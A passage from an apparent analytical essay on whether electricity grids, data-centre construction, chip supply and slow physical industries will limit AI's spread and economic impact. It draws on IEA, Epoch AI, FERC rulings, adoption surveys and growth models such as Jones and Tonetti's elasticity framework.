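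The IEA estimates that flexible connections could make room for 750 to 900 GW of the advanced-stage projects in queues worldwide, and that better use of existing lines could add another 450 to 700 GW. The combined estimate is 1,200 to 1,600 GW, at least about half of the more than 2,500 GW of projects waiting. These totals include solar farms, wind farms and batteries as well as large users, so they do not mean that there is room for 1,200 GW of data centres.

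Some improvements to existing lines are quick. Dynamic line rating, which adjusts a line's limit to the weather (wind cools the wires, so they can carry more), takes one to two years and adds 20 to 30% to capacity. But the IEA thinks it could be used on only 5 to 15% of the global grid, and the extra capacity may not be available on a hot, still afternoon when demand is high. Replacing the wires adds 50 to 100% to capacity and is much more reliable, but takes three to four years.

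Data centres also leave some of their reserved capacity unused. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry-funded research group, found that large cloud companies' sites used an average of 75% of their grid-connected capacity, and smaller shared sites used 57%. Peak use would be higher than these averages, so a utility couldn't safely give all of the unused capacity to other customers.

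### Can data centres really cut their demand?

The technical evidence that data centres can adjust their power use is encouraging. In a British trial by National Grid, Nvidia, EPRI and the software company Emerald AI, a data centre reduced its power use to around 66% in less than a minute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia-backed trial shows AI data centers can flexibly adjust power use*. CNA's October 2026 explainer, *Data centers' 'flexible' power usage could save the grid billions*, describes an EPRI survey in which operators reported that they could cut their peaks by 10 to 30%, depending on the type of site, and some large ones by more. It also cites a Duke University estimate that flexible data centres could save $40 to $150 billion of investment over a decade.

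The 300 MW example needs a much deeper cut, of more than 80%. The computers alone probably couldn't achieve that without stopping most of their work, so the site would need its own batteries or generators as well. Researchers at Princeton and two software companies, encoord and Camus, argue for this combination. *For data centers, a little flexibility goes a long way* (Roberts, 2026) describes the proposal that data centres able to run on their own supply for perhaps 10 to 20% of the time could connect much sooner. Camus sells software for flexible connections, so it has a commercial interest in the proposal.

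OpenAI has agreed to cut the grid demand of a planned 3.2 GW site in Georgia by up to 1 GW when the grid is under strain. Such deals were still mostly pilots or one-off agreements in October 2026, according to CNA. Companies may be more willing to sign them as the alternative becomes waiting longer for a grid connection or generating power on site with turbines that also have a waiting list.

The strongest evidence against Gillett's view is the shortfall in PJM's 2027/28 auction, in which it pays power plants to be available. Jones Day's *FERC Issues Anticipated Order On Data Center Co-Location In PJM Region* (2026) reports that the auction fell 6,600 MW short of what PJM needs for reliability. PJM is therefore short of power plants at the peak, and connecting more data centres on conventional terms would worsen the shortage.

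The shortfall is also a reason to offer flexible connections, since users who cut their demand when the grid is busiest would add little to the peak. But these connections only help while there are enough hours with spare capacity. As more data centres use up that capacity, each new one would have to reduce its demand more often, until waiting for a new line or power plant looked better than being cut off.

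### Rule changes in 2026

American regulators have gone furthest in reforming the queue to connect power plants to the grid. The old system was first-come, first-served, so a developer could gain by applying early, even without land or finance, and a finished design might wait behind a speculative one. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, changed this with Order 2023. Grid operators now study projects in groups and require more proof that each project is ready.

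The shorter waits for plants completed in 2026 are weak evidence that the order worked, because the median plant joined the queue in about 2021, before FERC issued the order. The order should affect sooner how long projects stay in the queue before they are abandoned. Interconnection.fyi reports that the median time for abandoned projects fell from 40 months in 2024 to 35 in 2025 and 21 in the first half of 2026, which fits the order's aim of weeding out weak projects early. Some removals were purely administrative, such as PJM's removal of 353 old projects, with a capacity of 43 GW, that had not moved to its new process.

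Texas provides older evidence that flexible rules help. pv magazine USA's *ERCOT outperformed on interconnection in 2024 likely due to connect and manage* (2026) attributes the state's faster connection of power plants to its "connect and manage" policy. Under this policy, the grid operator, ERCOT, lets plants connect before all the wider grid upgrades are finished and restricts their output when lines are congested.

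Rules for large users have changed more slowly. Utilities used to handle each one individually, and ESIG (2026) argues that existing procedures cannot keep the grid reliable with so many requests to connect. In December 2025, FERC ordered PJM to create new services for users located beside a power plant, including one that supplies interruptible power until the grid upgrades for a full connection are complete (Mondaq, *FERC Directs PJM To Facilitate Faster Integration Of Large Electric Loads*).

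On 18 June 2026, FERC largely upheld that order. It also told all regional grid operators under its authority to show that their rules for large users were adequate or propose new ones (National Law Review, *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load, Behind-the-Meter Generation*, 2026). Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed to act (Howland, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*, 2026).

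PJM then proposed a broader plan that included an interim service and rules for large users that bring their own new generating capacity. When power was short, PJM would have cut supply to large users without matching new generation. FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October. According to Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, the commission found that the proposal to cut supply intruded on the states' jurisdiction and might be discriminatory.

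Texas, which runs its own grid mostly outside FERC's authority, has been working on a formal standard for large users and a system for studying their requests in batches. UT Austin's *UT Symposium on Large Loads Report, Phase 3* supports both, but notes that officials developed them largely in parallel and that it is unclear how well they will work together.

A utility can connect a flexible user without waiting for a new line, so good rules for connecting such users could save years for projects now in the queue. PJM's experience suggests that agreeing on those rules can take a year or more. Once data centres have used up the spare capacity on existing lines, further growth will again depend on new lines, which take seven years or more.

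## Data centres and chips

A data centre may wait years for a grid connection. Such delays do not necessarily limit the world's supply of computing power, because companies can build elsewhere, generate their own electricity or get more computing out of their existing connections.

A data centre has several layers, and they last for very different lengths of time:

| Layer | Service life | Time to build or obtain |
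|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | Several years (disputed) | About 4 months to make a chip, plus any queue |
| Cooling equipment | About 20 years | About 5 months to fit out a finished building |
| Transformers and switchgear | About 33 years | 2–3 years for large transformers, sometimes 4 |
| Building | 31–36 years | Under 2 years from empty land to operation |
| Grid connection | 33–45 years | 5–10 years in many places |

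The service lives for buildings and electrical equipment are BEA's figures for the nearest kinds of asset, and the 20 years for cooling is a rule of thumb among engineers. The times for chips and buildings come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres through satellite images and permits. Its *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. Epoch AI allows 150 days of that for fitting out the building once the roof is on.

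The parts of a data centre that take longest to obtain also tend to last longest. An owner with a grid connection can therefore use it for several generations of chips, much as DuPont kept installing new production lines in its 1929 plant.

### How long chips stay worth running

In November 2025 the investor Michael Burry argued that technology companies were overstating their profits by spreading the cost of servers over five or six years, even though new chips appear every two or three. In *AI Chip Sales*, Epoch AI calls chip lifetimes "a matter of controversy", but thinks many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are still in service.

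Salter's rule gives a rough idea of when better chips justify scrapping old ones. The electricity to run 1 kilowatt (kW) of old computers all year costs about $700 at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Suppose new computers cost $20,000 per kW, a little under half of the IEA's figure for a complete AI data centre, and last five years. At 5% interest, the new computers cost about $4,600 per kW a year.

The energy efficiency of leading AI chips improves by about 40% a year, according to Epoch AI. After three years, 0.36 kW of new computers could do the work of 1 kW of old ones. The new computers would cost about $1,700 a year and save only $450 a year in electricity, so keeping the old ones would be cheaper. Replacement breaks even after about six years, when new computers need only 13% of the power. This is close to the useful lives the companies assume in their accounts, though more expensive electricity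 or cheaper chips would make replacement break even sooner.

If a data centre can't get more power, its owner has a strong reason to replace old chips that still work. Each kilowatt used by three-year-old chips produces about a third of the computing it would with new ones, and the lost computing is worth far more than the electricity. If chips are scarcer than power, owners will run old ones alongside the new. A chip's useful life therefore depends partly on how hard it is to get a bigger grid connection.

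For now, chip lifetimes hardly affect how fast the stock of computing power grows. Epoch AI found that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, the last two years' sales make up about 84% of all the computing power ever sold, so it makes little difference whether the older chips are still running. Lifetimes would matter much more if growth stopped, because companies whose chips last five years would have to replace a fifth of them every year to keep the stock from shrinking.

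### Why new servers do not fit old halls

The power density of AI servers, or the power they draw in a given space, rose 11-fold between 2020 and 2025, according to the IEA. It expects a further fourfold rise by 2027. A single rack, a cabinet of servers about the size of a large refrigerator, could then have the same peak demand as 65 households.

Together, those two increases raise the power needed per rack 44-fold. A hall with enough power and cooling for 100 AI racks in 2020 could therefore run only two 2027 racks, leaving nearly all of its floor empty.

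Even the two racks would be hard to install. Each would give off as much heat as 30 gas boilers, which is too much for the fans in an air-cooled hall. The investment firm Activant Capital points out that liquid cooling takes up floor space that tightly packed older halls don't have. A rack can also weigh more than a pick-up truck, so the floor may need strengthening. Cabling is another obstacle, because older networks mostly carry traffic between servers and outside users, while training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange data with each other constantly.

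Owners can retrofit an old data hall with new pipes, power distribution and cabling, or keep it for ordinary computing that needs less power per rack. But if a new grid connection takes five years or more, the existing connection may be worth more than the hall. Owners could then reasonably gut or demolish a building with decades of life left so that they can reuse its power supply.

### How fast capacity is growing

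Epoch AI estimates that powering all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 GW, close to New York State's peak demand of 31 GW. It multiplied the number of chips sold by their rated power, and then by 2.5 to cover cooling, networking and other overheads. This assumes that every chip is installed and running at full power. Epoch AI's chip sales database uses a multiplier of roughly 2 for overheads, which would reduce the total to 24 GW.

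The computing power of chips sold each quarter has continued to grow in 2026, though more slowly than in 2023, when it grew about sixfold in a year. There are some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. The IEA's satellite tracking shows that the capacity of data centres designed for AI more than tripled in the 18 months before its April 2026 report.

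The biggest sites are growing quickly too. Since mid-2024, the record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months. This implies about 43% more computing per watt each year, close to the 40% figure for chip efficiency.

Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects America's biggest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters this year, roughly 2% of American GDP, and puts the worldwide total at almost $1 trillion. The IEA reports that capital spending by the largest technology companies exceeded $400 billion in 2025 and expects it to rise another 75% in 2026.

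These sums are large even for the companies spending them. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. The IEA warns that the pace of building now depends on the mood of investors. Epoch AI's case study of Anthropic, published in August, concluded, however, that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit.

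### Planned and delivered capacity in 2026

American developers were due to open about 12 GW of data centres in 2026, according to Sightline Climate figures quoted in Slashdot's *Half of Planned US Data Center Builds Have Been Delayed or Canceled*. In April, Bloomberg reported that about half the data centres due that year faced delay or cancellation, and many others repeated the story, including Wilkins in *Almost Half of US Data Centers That Were Supposed to Open*.

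Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) reject that claim in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* and argue that analysts should check each site's filings instead. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells such site-by-site data. MSI Economics' count looks more like Bloomberg's, with less than half of the capacity due in 2026 under construction. Even fast projects usually take more than a year, so most of the sites that had not broken ground by spring will not open in 2026.

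But "delayed or cancelled" covers both a site that opens in February 2027 and one that never opens. A delay of a few months hardly matters for the spread of AI. A full count for 2026 won't be possible until the year is over.

In April 2026, OpenAI's Stargate project had 0.3 GW of capacity running in Texas and plans for more than 9 GW in the United States by 2029. To reach 9 GW by the end of 2029, it would have to double its capacity about every nine months.

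Some data centres are finished before they can get power. Bazilian and Baker (2026), in *Short circuit*, describe two in Silicon Valley that could not start operating because the equipment to supply them with electricity was unavailable.

### Is electricity the limit?

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the think tank CSIS, calls electricity "the most acutely binding constraint" on American computing capacity. Epoch AI disagreed in December 2025, arguing that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. The main reason, which Ostrovsky restates in *What you need to know about AI energy use* (2026), is that energy is cheap compared with hardware, so a company that can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power.

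A power plant for a 1 GW off-grid data centre costs about $5 billion, according to another SemiAnalysis report, *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). A 1 GW site costs $40 to $50 billion, based on the IEA's figures. Even if the plant cost twice as much, the whole project would cost only about 10% more.

Holbrook and colleagues also estimate that selling access to AI models can bring in $100 billion a year per gigawatt, enough to pay for the plant in 20 days. That can't be typical, because across all 30 GW it would mean $3 trillion a year, many times what AI companies earn. But even at a twentieth of the estimate, a year's revenue would roughly equal the price of the plant.

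Location is also less of a constraint than it looks, because a company could spread training over several sites. Ostrovsky expects that training a leading model could need 10 GW by the end of the decade, more than the roughly 7 GW capacity of the largest American power plant. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes how each site would process part of every batch of data and calculate how to adjust the model. The sites would then combine their results before updating the model. Epoch AI illustrates this with a 10 GW training run across about a dozen sites, though it expects developers to build bigger single sites first.

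The IEA is more cautious, projecting that data centres will use 950 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025. The 2030 figure is close to its projection a year earlier, despite a surge in investment and planned projects since then. The IEA says bottlenecks in energy equipment and chip manufacturing have made faster growth less likely in the near term. It sees more room for growth after 2030, once investment has relieved some of these bottlenecks.

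The two forecasts are closer than the arguments suggest. The IEA expects electricity use at AI-focused data centres to triple by 2030. If capacity did the same, the world would have about 90 GW. Ostrovsky writes that American AI data centres could reach 100 GW by then if the trend continues. About 72% of AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so that would mean roughly 140 GW worldwide. At the IEA's own growth rate, the extra 50 GW would take about two more years. (The comparison is loose, because capacity and electricity use are different measures.)

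### Generating power on site

On-site generation is the main reason to think companies can get around the grid. xAI's first Memphis data centre could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid when it opened in 2024, so the company installed 422 MW of gas turbines (Works in Progress, *Why American data centers can't plug in*, 2026). Ostrovsky notes that xAI brought a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days.

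On-site power, once unusual at AI data centres, is now common. Holbrook and colleagues count 75 GW of firm equipment orders for it, about 20 GW of which came in the second quarter of 2026. But they expect only about 3 GW of American data-centre computing to run on such power by the end of 2026.

The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas power at data centres by 2030. This is much lower than the orders suggest, partly because the estimate is older than many of them. Another reason is that many projects may not be built soon. When the IEA checked American projects by satellite, only about a fifth had started clearing land or building. The IEA also calculates that an off-grid site has to install 30 to 70% more generating capacity than it needs, to cover breakdowns and jumps in demand. A 1 GW off-grid data centre may therefore take up to 1.7 GW of equipment off the market.

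Oracle's Project Jupiter in New Mexico shows what can go wrong between ordering equipment and getting electricity. The developer first planned two groups of gas turbines and asked for a limit of just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year for each group. Above that level, a plant faces a much longer federal review.

The state regulator objected that limits so close to the threshold were unenforceable, and the developer lowered them. After about 7,000 public comments, the developer withdrew the applications in April 2026 and switched to fuel cells, which produce electricity from gas without burning it. In August the state's supreme court paused the new permit proceedings. The pipeline was also due in August but didn't yet have an approved route, and Holbrook and colleagues expect the first gas in April or May 2027.

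An off-grid site also has to handle fluctuations in its own power demand. At xAI's first Memphis site, demand jumped by 10 to 20 MW several times a second, which wears out turbine shafts. The company added 150 MW of batteries to smooth the demand.

Paying more helps buyers get equipment sooner, but partly by moving them ahead of other customers rather than by increasing supply. Holbrook and colleagues report that new turbine orders now have delivery dates after 2030, and that one buyer took over another customer's earlier slot at a total cost 46% above the factory price.

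High prices have also brought in new suppliers. The number of manufacturers with large off-grid data-centre orders rose from 12 to 22 in a year. Many make piston engines, which utilities rarely buy, so their orders add to the supply of generators instead of diverting turbines from the grid. One engine maker, INNIO, plans to expand from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to around 10 GW by 2030, growing about 23% a year, compared with 10 to 15% at Siemens Energy.

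### The parts that both routes need

*Supply Chain, Energy, and AI Nexus* (2026), by the research organisation RAND, concludes that leaving the grid mostly doesn't avoid the equipment shortage. The researchers listed 220 components, 113 for grid-connected power and 107 for equipment at the data centre. They scored the supply risk of critical components on measures such as the number of suppliers, the number of countries or firms importing them, how much trade fluctuates and whether imports are falling.

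RAND found that parts for generating electricity were generally more vulnerable than parts for transmitting it, with gas and steam turbines among the riskiest. A company that builds its own power plant can avoid the wait for a transmission line, but it still needs many of the scarcest parts. Holbrook and colleagues report the same problem in the market, where they think the shortage is shifting from generators to the surrounding transformers and switchgear, which data centres also need for their own electrical systems.

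RAND then modelled how supply disruptions could affect power capacity by 2030, using illustrative scenarios, not forecasts. Available capacity from new grid-connected generation fell by 7 to 31% compared with a case without additional delays. For on-site generation, disruption to batteries reduced effective capacity by about 8%. Even a 31% loss would only delay growth. If a data-centre fleet's power needs doubled every year and equipment makers could keep pace, it would make up that loss in about six months.

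Power shortages have delayed individual data centres. But companies would be unlikely to keep buying 2.5 times as much computing power each year if they expected most of it to sit unused. Epoch AI's sales figures count chips delivered, not chips in operation, so some of those chips probably don't have electricity yet. The evidence so far suggests that slow power infrastructure is delaying AI companies by months or perhaps a couple of years, not decades, and adding heavily to their costs.

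### Memory, packaging and chip factories

Companies would still run short of chips even if electricity were unlimited. A modern AI chip combines logic, which does the calculations, with high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep up with the calculations. A manufacturing step called advanced packaging joins the two with very short, dense connections.

Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC increased its packaging capacity from about 15,000 wafers (the silicon discs that carry the chips) a month at the end of 2023 to about 70,000 at the end of 2025, based on figures collected by Epoch AI. This nearly fivefold increase was far faster than any expansion at the turbine makers.

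As packaging became easier to get, memory ran short. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, and all three have effectively sold out. Both Epoch AI and the IEA expect the shortage to last through 2027. *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* reports that in June 2026 Nvidia approved all three as suppliers of its next memory type, but the approvals don't add production lines. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new lines and machines.

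Advanced logic chips may be the next bottleneck. Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic chips. They could get more logic chips without waiting for a new factory by outbidding phone and laptop makers, but that reserve won't last long. If AI's use of logic wafers grew 2.5-fold a year, it would rise from 12% of 2025 output to the equivalent of 75% in two years. Wafer use will probably grow more slowly than that, because newer chips do more computing per wafer.

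Data centres need both chips and electricity, so a shortage of one can hide a shortage of the other. If memory makers doubled their output tomorrow, many more data centres would compete for transformers and grid connections.

### More work from the same site

A data centre with a fixed power supply can still serve more people as each task takes less computing. The IEA reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, thanks to better software and hardware.

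Ostrovsky estimates that one short chatbot question uses about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy for developing the model. At that rate, a 100 MW site that only answers such questions could answer around 170 million an hour. If energy efficiency improved tenfold, the same site could answer around 1.7 billion an hour. The owner would need to replace some chips to get the full gain, but would not need a new power line.

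Newer chips also suit AI agents better, because agents depend heavily on memory and on communication between chips. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

But the tasks people give AI also change. The IEA notes that video, reasoning and agent tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as simple text. If each task took 500 times as much energy, the improved site could complete only about 3.3 million an hour, one-fiftieth of the number of questions it could answer before the improvement. This helps explain why electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by 50% in 2025, even as the energy needed for each task fell.

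## Which uses of AI need new physical equipment

Premise 3 is that much of AI's economic value depends on new or changed infrastructure. Some uses clearly need none. People who repair machines now ask AI which tools to use and how best to make a repair, according to The New Republic's *A New Study Suggests That Robots Aren’t Taking Your Job Anytime Soon*. They already own phones and do the physical work themselves. Automating that work would require building robots.

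AI uses fall roughly into four groups:

| What the use needs | Example | Main causes of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Existing phones, computers and networks | A mechanic asks a chatbot how to fix a pump | Habits and training |
| More data-centre capacity | Programmers run several coding agents all day | Chips and electricity |
| Sensors or controls on existing machines | A camera above a production line spots faulty parts | Fitting and testing at each site |
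| New machines or buildings | A robot rewires an old house | Developing the robot, then making enough of them |

The US Census Bureau gives computer vision for quality control as an example of AI use in its survey of firms. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, think that for at least several decades people will probably keep doing tasks such as rewiring a renovated building.

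Chatbots run in data centres, but ordinary questions need very little computing. Suppose 160 million people, roughly the whole American workforce, each asked 20 short questions a day. At Ostrovsky's estimate of 0.6 watt-hours a question, this would take an average of 80 MW, which is within the capacity of a single data centre. If each request took 500 times as much energy, as some agent tasks do, the total would be 40 GW, more than all the AI chips sold by the end of 2025 would draw. Workers can therefore add to the demand for data centres just by giving AI longer tasks.

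Many industries could use AI both with and without new equipment. A haulage firm needs new trucks, or at least new sensors on its old ones, before it can operate without drivers, but it can immediately start using software to plan better routes. How far premise 3 holds for haulage depends on how much of AI's value comes from removing the driver and how much comes from planning better routes.

### How fast AI software has spread

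If a lack of equipment is what slows AI adoption, uses that need only a phone or laptop should spread quickly. The number of users has grown fast, as this would predict.

The most detailed American figures come from a regular survey of working-age adults by the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming. Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* publishes the results, and the St. Louis Fed's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives the quarterly figures for work. The table also uses a late-2024 estimate from the economists' article *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Census Bureau data on firms from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, and a European Central Bank survey reported in the Cyprus Mail's *AI use at work doubles in two years, ECB survey finds* (2026).

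| Measure | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Americans aged 18–64 who use generative AI | 45% (late 2024) | 60.8% (August 2026) |
| American workers who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% (third quarter of 2024) | 39.2% (second quarter of 2026) |
| American work hours in which workers use it | 4.1% (third quarter of 2024) | 6.3% (second quarter of 2026) |
| American firms that use AI in any business function | 17.3% (November 2025) | 24.6% (early October 2026) |
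| Euro-area workers who use AI on the job | 26% (2024) | 52% (2026) |

The figure for firms is low partly because it counts all firms equally, regardless of size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) found that 18% of American firms used AI around the turn of the year, or 32% when weighted by employment. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) reports that by early October, about 41% of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with 23% of those with one to four. Older Census figures are much lower, but comparing them with newer ones doesn't accurately measure growth because the bureau asked a narrower question before November 2025.

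Spending records give a higher number. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September. The data come from customers of the payments company Ramp, who may be keener on new software than most firms. Software, publishing and finance firms in the data use AI the most, while construction firms, hotels and restaurants use it the least. This roughly fits premise 3, though manufacturers rank third, ahead of shops and health care.

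*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) reports that in most occupations, fewer than half of workers use generative AI. Even among people doing very similar work, some use it and others don't. They could presumably all get the same chatbot, so a shortage of equipment can't explain much of the difference.

The share of work hours in which workers use AI is also growing more slowly than the software improves. It rose by about 28% a year between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, it would reach half of all work hours in another eight years. The August 2026 survey found a lower share, 5.3%, and at the growth rate measured up to that point, reaching half would take about 17 years. These figures exclude agents that work unattended, so they probably understate how much work AI now does. But they suggest that even AI that needs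 no new equipment could take a decade or more to become routine.

### The comparison with the personal computer

Generative AI reached about 44% of American workers in a third of the time the personal computer took, according to the Harvard tracker. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* measures each technology's spread from the launch of its first mass-market product. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* compares AI with older household technologies, going back to electricity, and also concludes that AI is spreading faster than most.

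Narayanan and Kapoor object that counting users ignores how much they use the technology. Somebody who asks a chatbot one question a week counts the same as somebody who spent all day at a PC in 1985. They add that a PC was expensive, whereas anybody can try a chatbot for little or nothing. Measured in hours, they think, generative AI may have spread more slowly than the PC. The estimate Narayanan used for the share of work hours spent using generative AI is now out of date, but the latest figures are still only 5 or 6%. Settling the dispute would require good data on how many hours people spent using early PCs.

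The economist David Deming told the Harvard Gazette (2024) that generative AI probably spread quickly because people already had computers and the internet, whereas the first PCs were big and expensive. If he is right, chatbots spread fast because they run on equipment that households and firms had spent decades buying. Their rapid spread is then poor evidence of how fast driverless trucks, which need new equipment, will spread.

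### How much work can be done remotely

An AI should not need a body to do a job that a person can do from home with a laptop. The share of jobs that people can do remotely is therefore a rough guide to how much work AI could do without new machines at the workplace.

Dingel and Neiman (2020), in *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, classified every American occupation by whether people could do it entirely at home. Using employment counts, they found that 37% of jobs could be done this way. These jobs accounted for 46% of all wages, so they paid about 45% more on average than other jobs. They applied the same classification to 85 other countries and found that poorer countries have a smaller share of such jobs.

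Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?* reports an upper limit of 37% on the share of jobs that people can plausibly do entirely from home. This figure excludes much of the work that AI could do without new machines. It excludes a building inspector who spends half the week writing reports, because the other half is on site, and a mechanic who uses a chatbot. The figure may also overstate what AI could do, because clients may still want a human therapist or lawyer on a video call.

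Wages also make up only about two-thirds of American GDP, so 46% of wages is about 31% of GDP. Much of the rest goes to the owners of machines, buildings and land.

In CEPR's *How many jobs can be done at home?*, Dingel and Neiman warn against reading their figures as a share of output, because there are probably important complementarities between jobs that people can do at home and jobs they can't. For example, an architect can work from home, but the drawings are worth little unless someone constructs the building.

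### What happens when part of the work becomes free

Suppose a product takes ten hours to make, with six hours of design, ordering and paperwork and four hours of assembly. If AI cuts the first six hours to zero, each product still takes four hours. Output per hour rises to 2.5 times its previous level, and it can rise further only if assembly gets faster.

In general, if tasks that fill a share *s* of working time come to take no time, and the rest take as long as before, output per hour can rise to at most 1/(1 − *s*) times its old level. Most of the gain comes well before the time falls to zero. AI that did the paperwork ten times as fast would raise output per hour to 2.2 times its old level.

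When AI takes over a factory's paperwork, the factory gets the full gain in output only if the people who did that work can move to assembly. If it has just enough workbenches for its current assemblers, it can't make more products until it adds more benches. It would still save on office wages, but that is a much smaller gain.

Most firms have some choice about which inputs they use, and might, for instance, use more design time to save steel. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At σ = 0, firms need their inputs in fixed proportions. Between 0 and 1, inputs are complements that can partly replace each other, but each remains essential. At 1 or more, firms could in principle do without scarce inputs.

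Jones and Tonetti use this to calculate what happens when tasks that make up a share *s* of costs become free, while the quantity of everything else stays the same:

output gain = (1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The table shows how quickly the ceiling rises with σ. The last column assumes that labour is the only cost and that everyone whose work AI takes over moves to the remaining tasks. This multiplies the gain by a further 1/(1 − *s*).

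| σ | One-third of costs free | 60% free | 60% free, and workers move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (no gain) | 1 (no gain) | 2.5 times |
| 0.3 | 1.19 times | 1.5 times | 3.7 times |
| 0.5 | 1.5 times | 2.5 times | 6.3 times |
| 0.75 | 3.4 times | 16 times | 39 times |

Jones and Tonetti assume that all the thinking work a remote worker could do at a computer accounts for one-third of GDP, close to the 31% implied by Dingel and Neiman's wage figure. At that share, making all of this work free might raise output by only a fifth or more than triple it, depending on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks.

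Jones and Tonetti prefer a value of 0.3 for the elasticity of substitution between tasks. An analysis of many earlier studies put the elasticity between capital and labour at about 0.3, and two recent papers put it between 0.4 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti argue that these estimates are upper limits for the elasticity between tasks, because they include the effect of firms switching tasks from workers to machines.

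Their other evidence comes from computers. When σ is below 1, an input that becomes very cheap and plentiful earns a smaller share of income. Computers earned about 3.7% of American business income before the dot-com boom and 4.3% at its height, but only 3.0% recently, even though computing power grew enormously. Jones (2026) notes in a related essay, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, that people have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

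This is decent evidence about computers that needed a person to tell them what to do, but weaker evidence about AI agents, which can decide more on their own. The elasticity is probably also higher over decades than over a few years, since firms have time to redesign their products around whatever has become cheap.

### Why slow industries take up more of the economy

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol observed that industries with slow productivity growth tend to take up a growing share of the economy, an effect now called cost disease. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* explains it with an imaginary economy that produces only essays and buildings. If AI makes writing 100 times as fast but doesn't speed up construction, the economy may only double.

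Suppose half of workers write, half build, and people always want the two products in the same proportion. If AI makes writing 100 times as fast, the economy can make almost twice as much of both, but construction then takes 99% of workers and 99% of spending. Making writing another 100 times as fast would raise total output by only about 1%. From then on, the economy could grow hardly any faster than construction.

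Much of American GDP already comes from inefficient sectors, many of them run or subsidised by government. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow*, Cowen (2025) expects these sectors to be slow to use AI well, and to hold back overall growth more as AI improves elsewhere. He gives the example of drug companies that use AI to find ten times as many good ideas but then have to wait for the regulator to approve them.

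Cowen guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to economic growth, which would make the economy about 16% larger after 30 years than it would be without AI. He says that, with compounding, the world would be very different in a few decades, but 16% is a modest gain from a technology that can already do day-long tasks.

Cowen's essay names mostly institutional obstacles, and energy is the only physical one. The infrastructure argument depends on there being sectors that are slow because of their equipment. The Gradient's essay points to housing, energy, transport and health care, which together make up more than a third of American GDP and combine heavy regulation with complex physical work. Faster permits would not remove a builder's need for cranes and crews.

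### Ways around the slow industries

Cost disease is severe only if people keep wanting about as much of what the slow industries produce. They may instead buy more of whatever has become cheap. Some firms already hold video calls instead of flying staff to meetings, so better software can reduce the need for aircraft.

Suppose people spend half their money on digital services and half on physical goods, and AI cuts the price of the services by 90%. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is 0.5, the services' share of spending falls to 24%, and physical goods dominate, as Cowen expects. If the elasticity is 1.5, the services' share rises to 76%, and they dominate instead.

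The elasticity surely differs from one product to another. Online lessons can replace some lecture halls, but nothing digital replaces food or heating. As people get richer they may also want bigger houses and more travel, which would push spending back towards physical goods. The history of computers' income share suggests a shift towards the cheap product can last some years and then reverse.

AI can also speed up the slow part of production by getting more out of existing equipment. If better scheduling raised output per hour of assembly by 25% in the ten-hour example, the ceiling would rise from 2.5 times to 3.1 times. A haulage firm whose trucks run empty for 30% of their miles could carry 21% more freight by cutting that share to 15%. A factory that scraps 5% of its parts would ship 4% more if AI design tools and cameras helped it cut scrap to 1%.

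Most of these gains happen only once. A truck that is always full can't carry more, and a machine that runs 40 hours a week can do at most about four times as much work by running day and night. A fourfold gain would still be very valuable to an industry that takes twenty years to replace its machines. Extra shifts would need more operators, or controls that let the machines run unattended, and would wear the machines out sooner.

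### A growth model with bottlenecks

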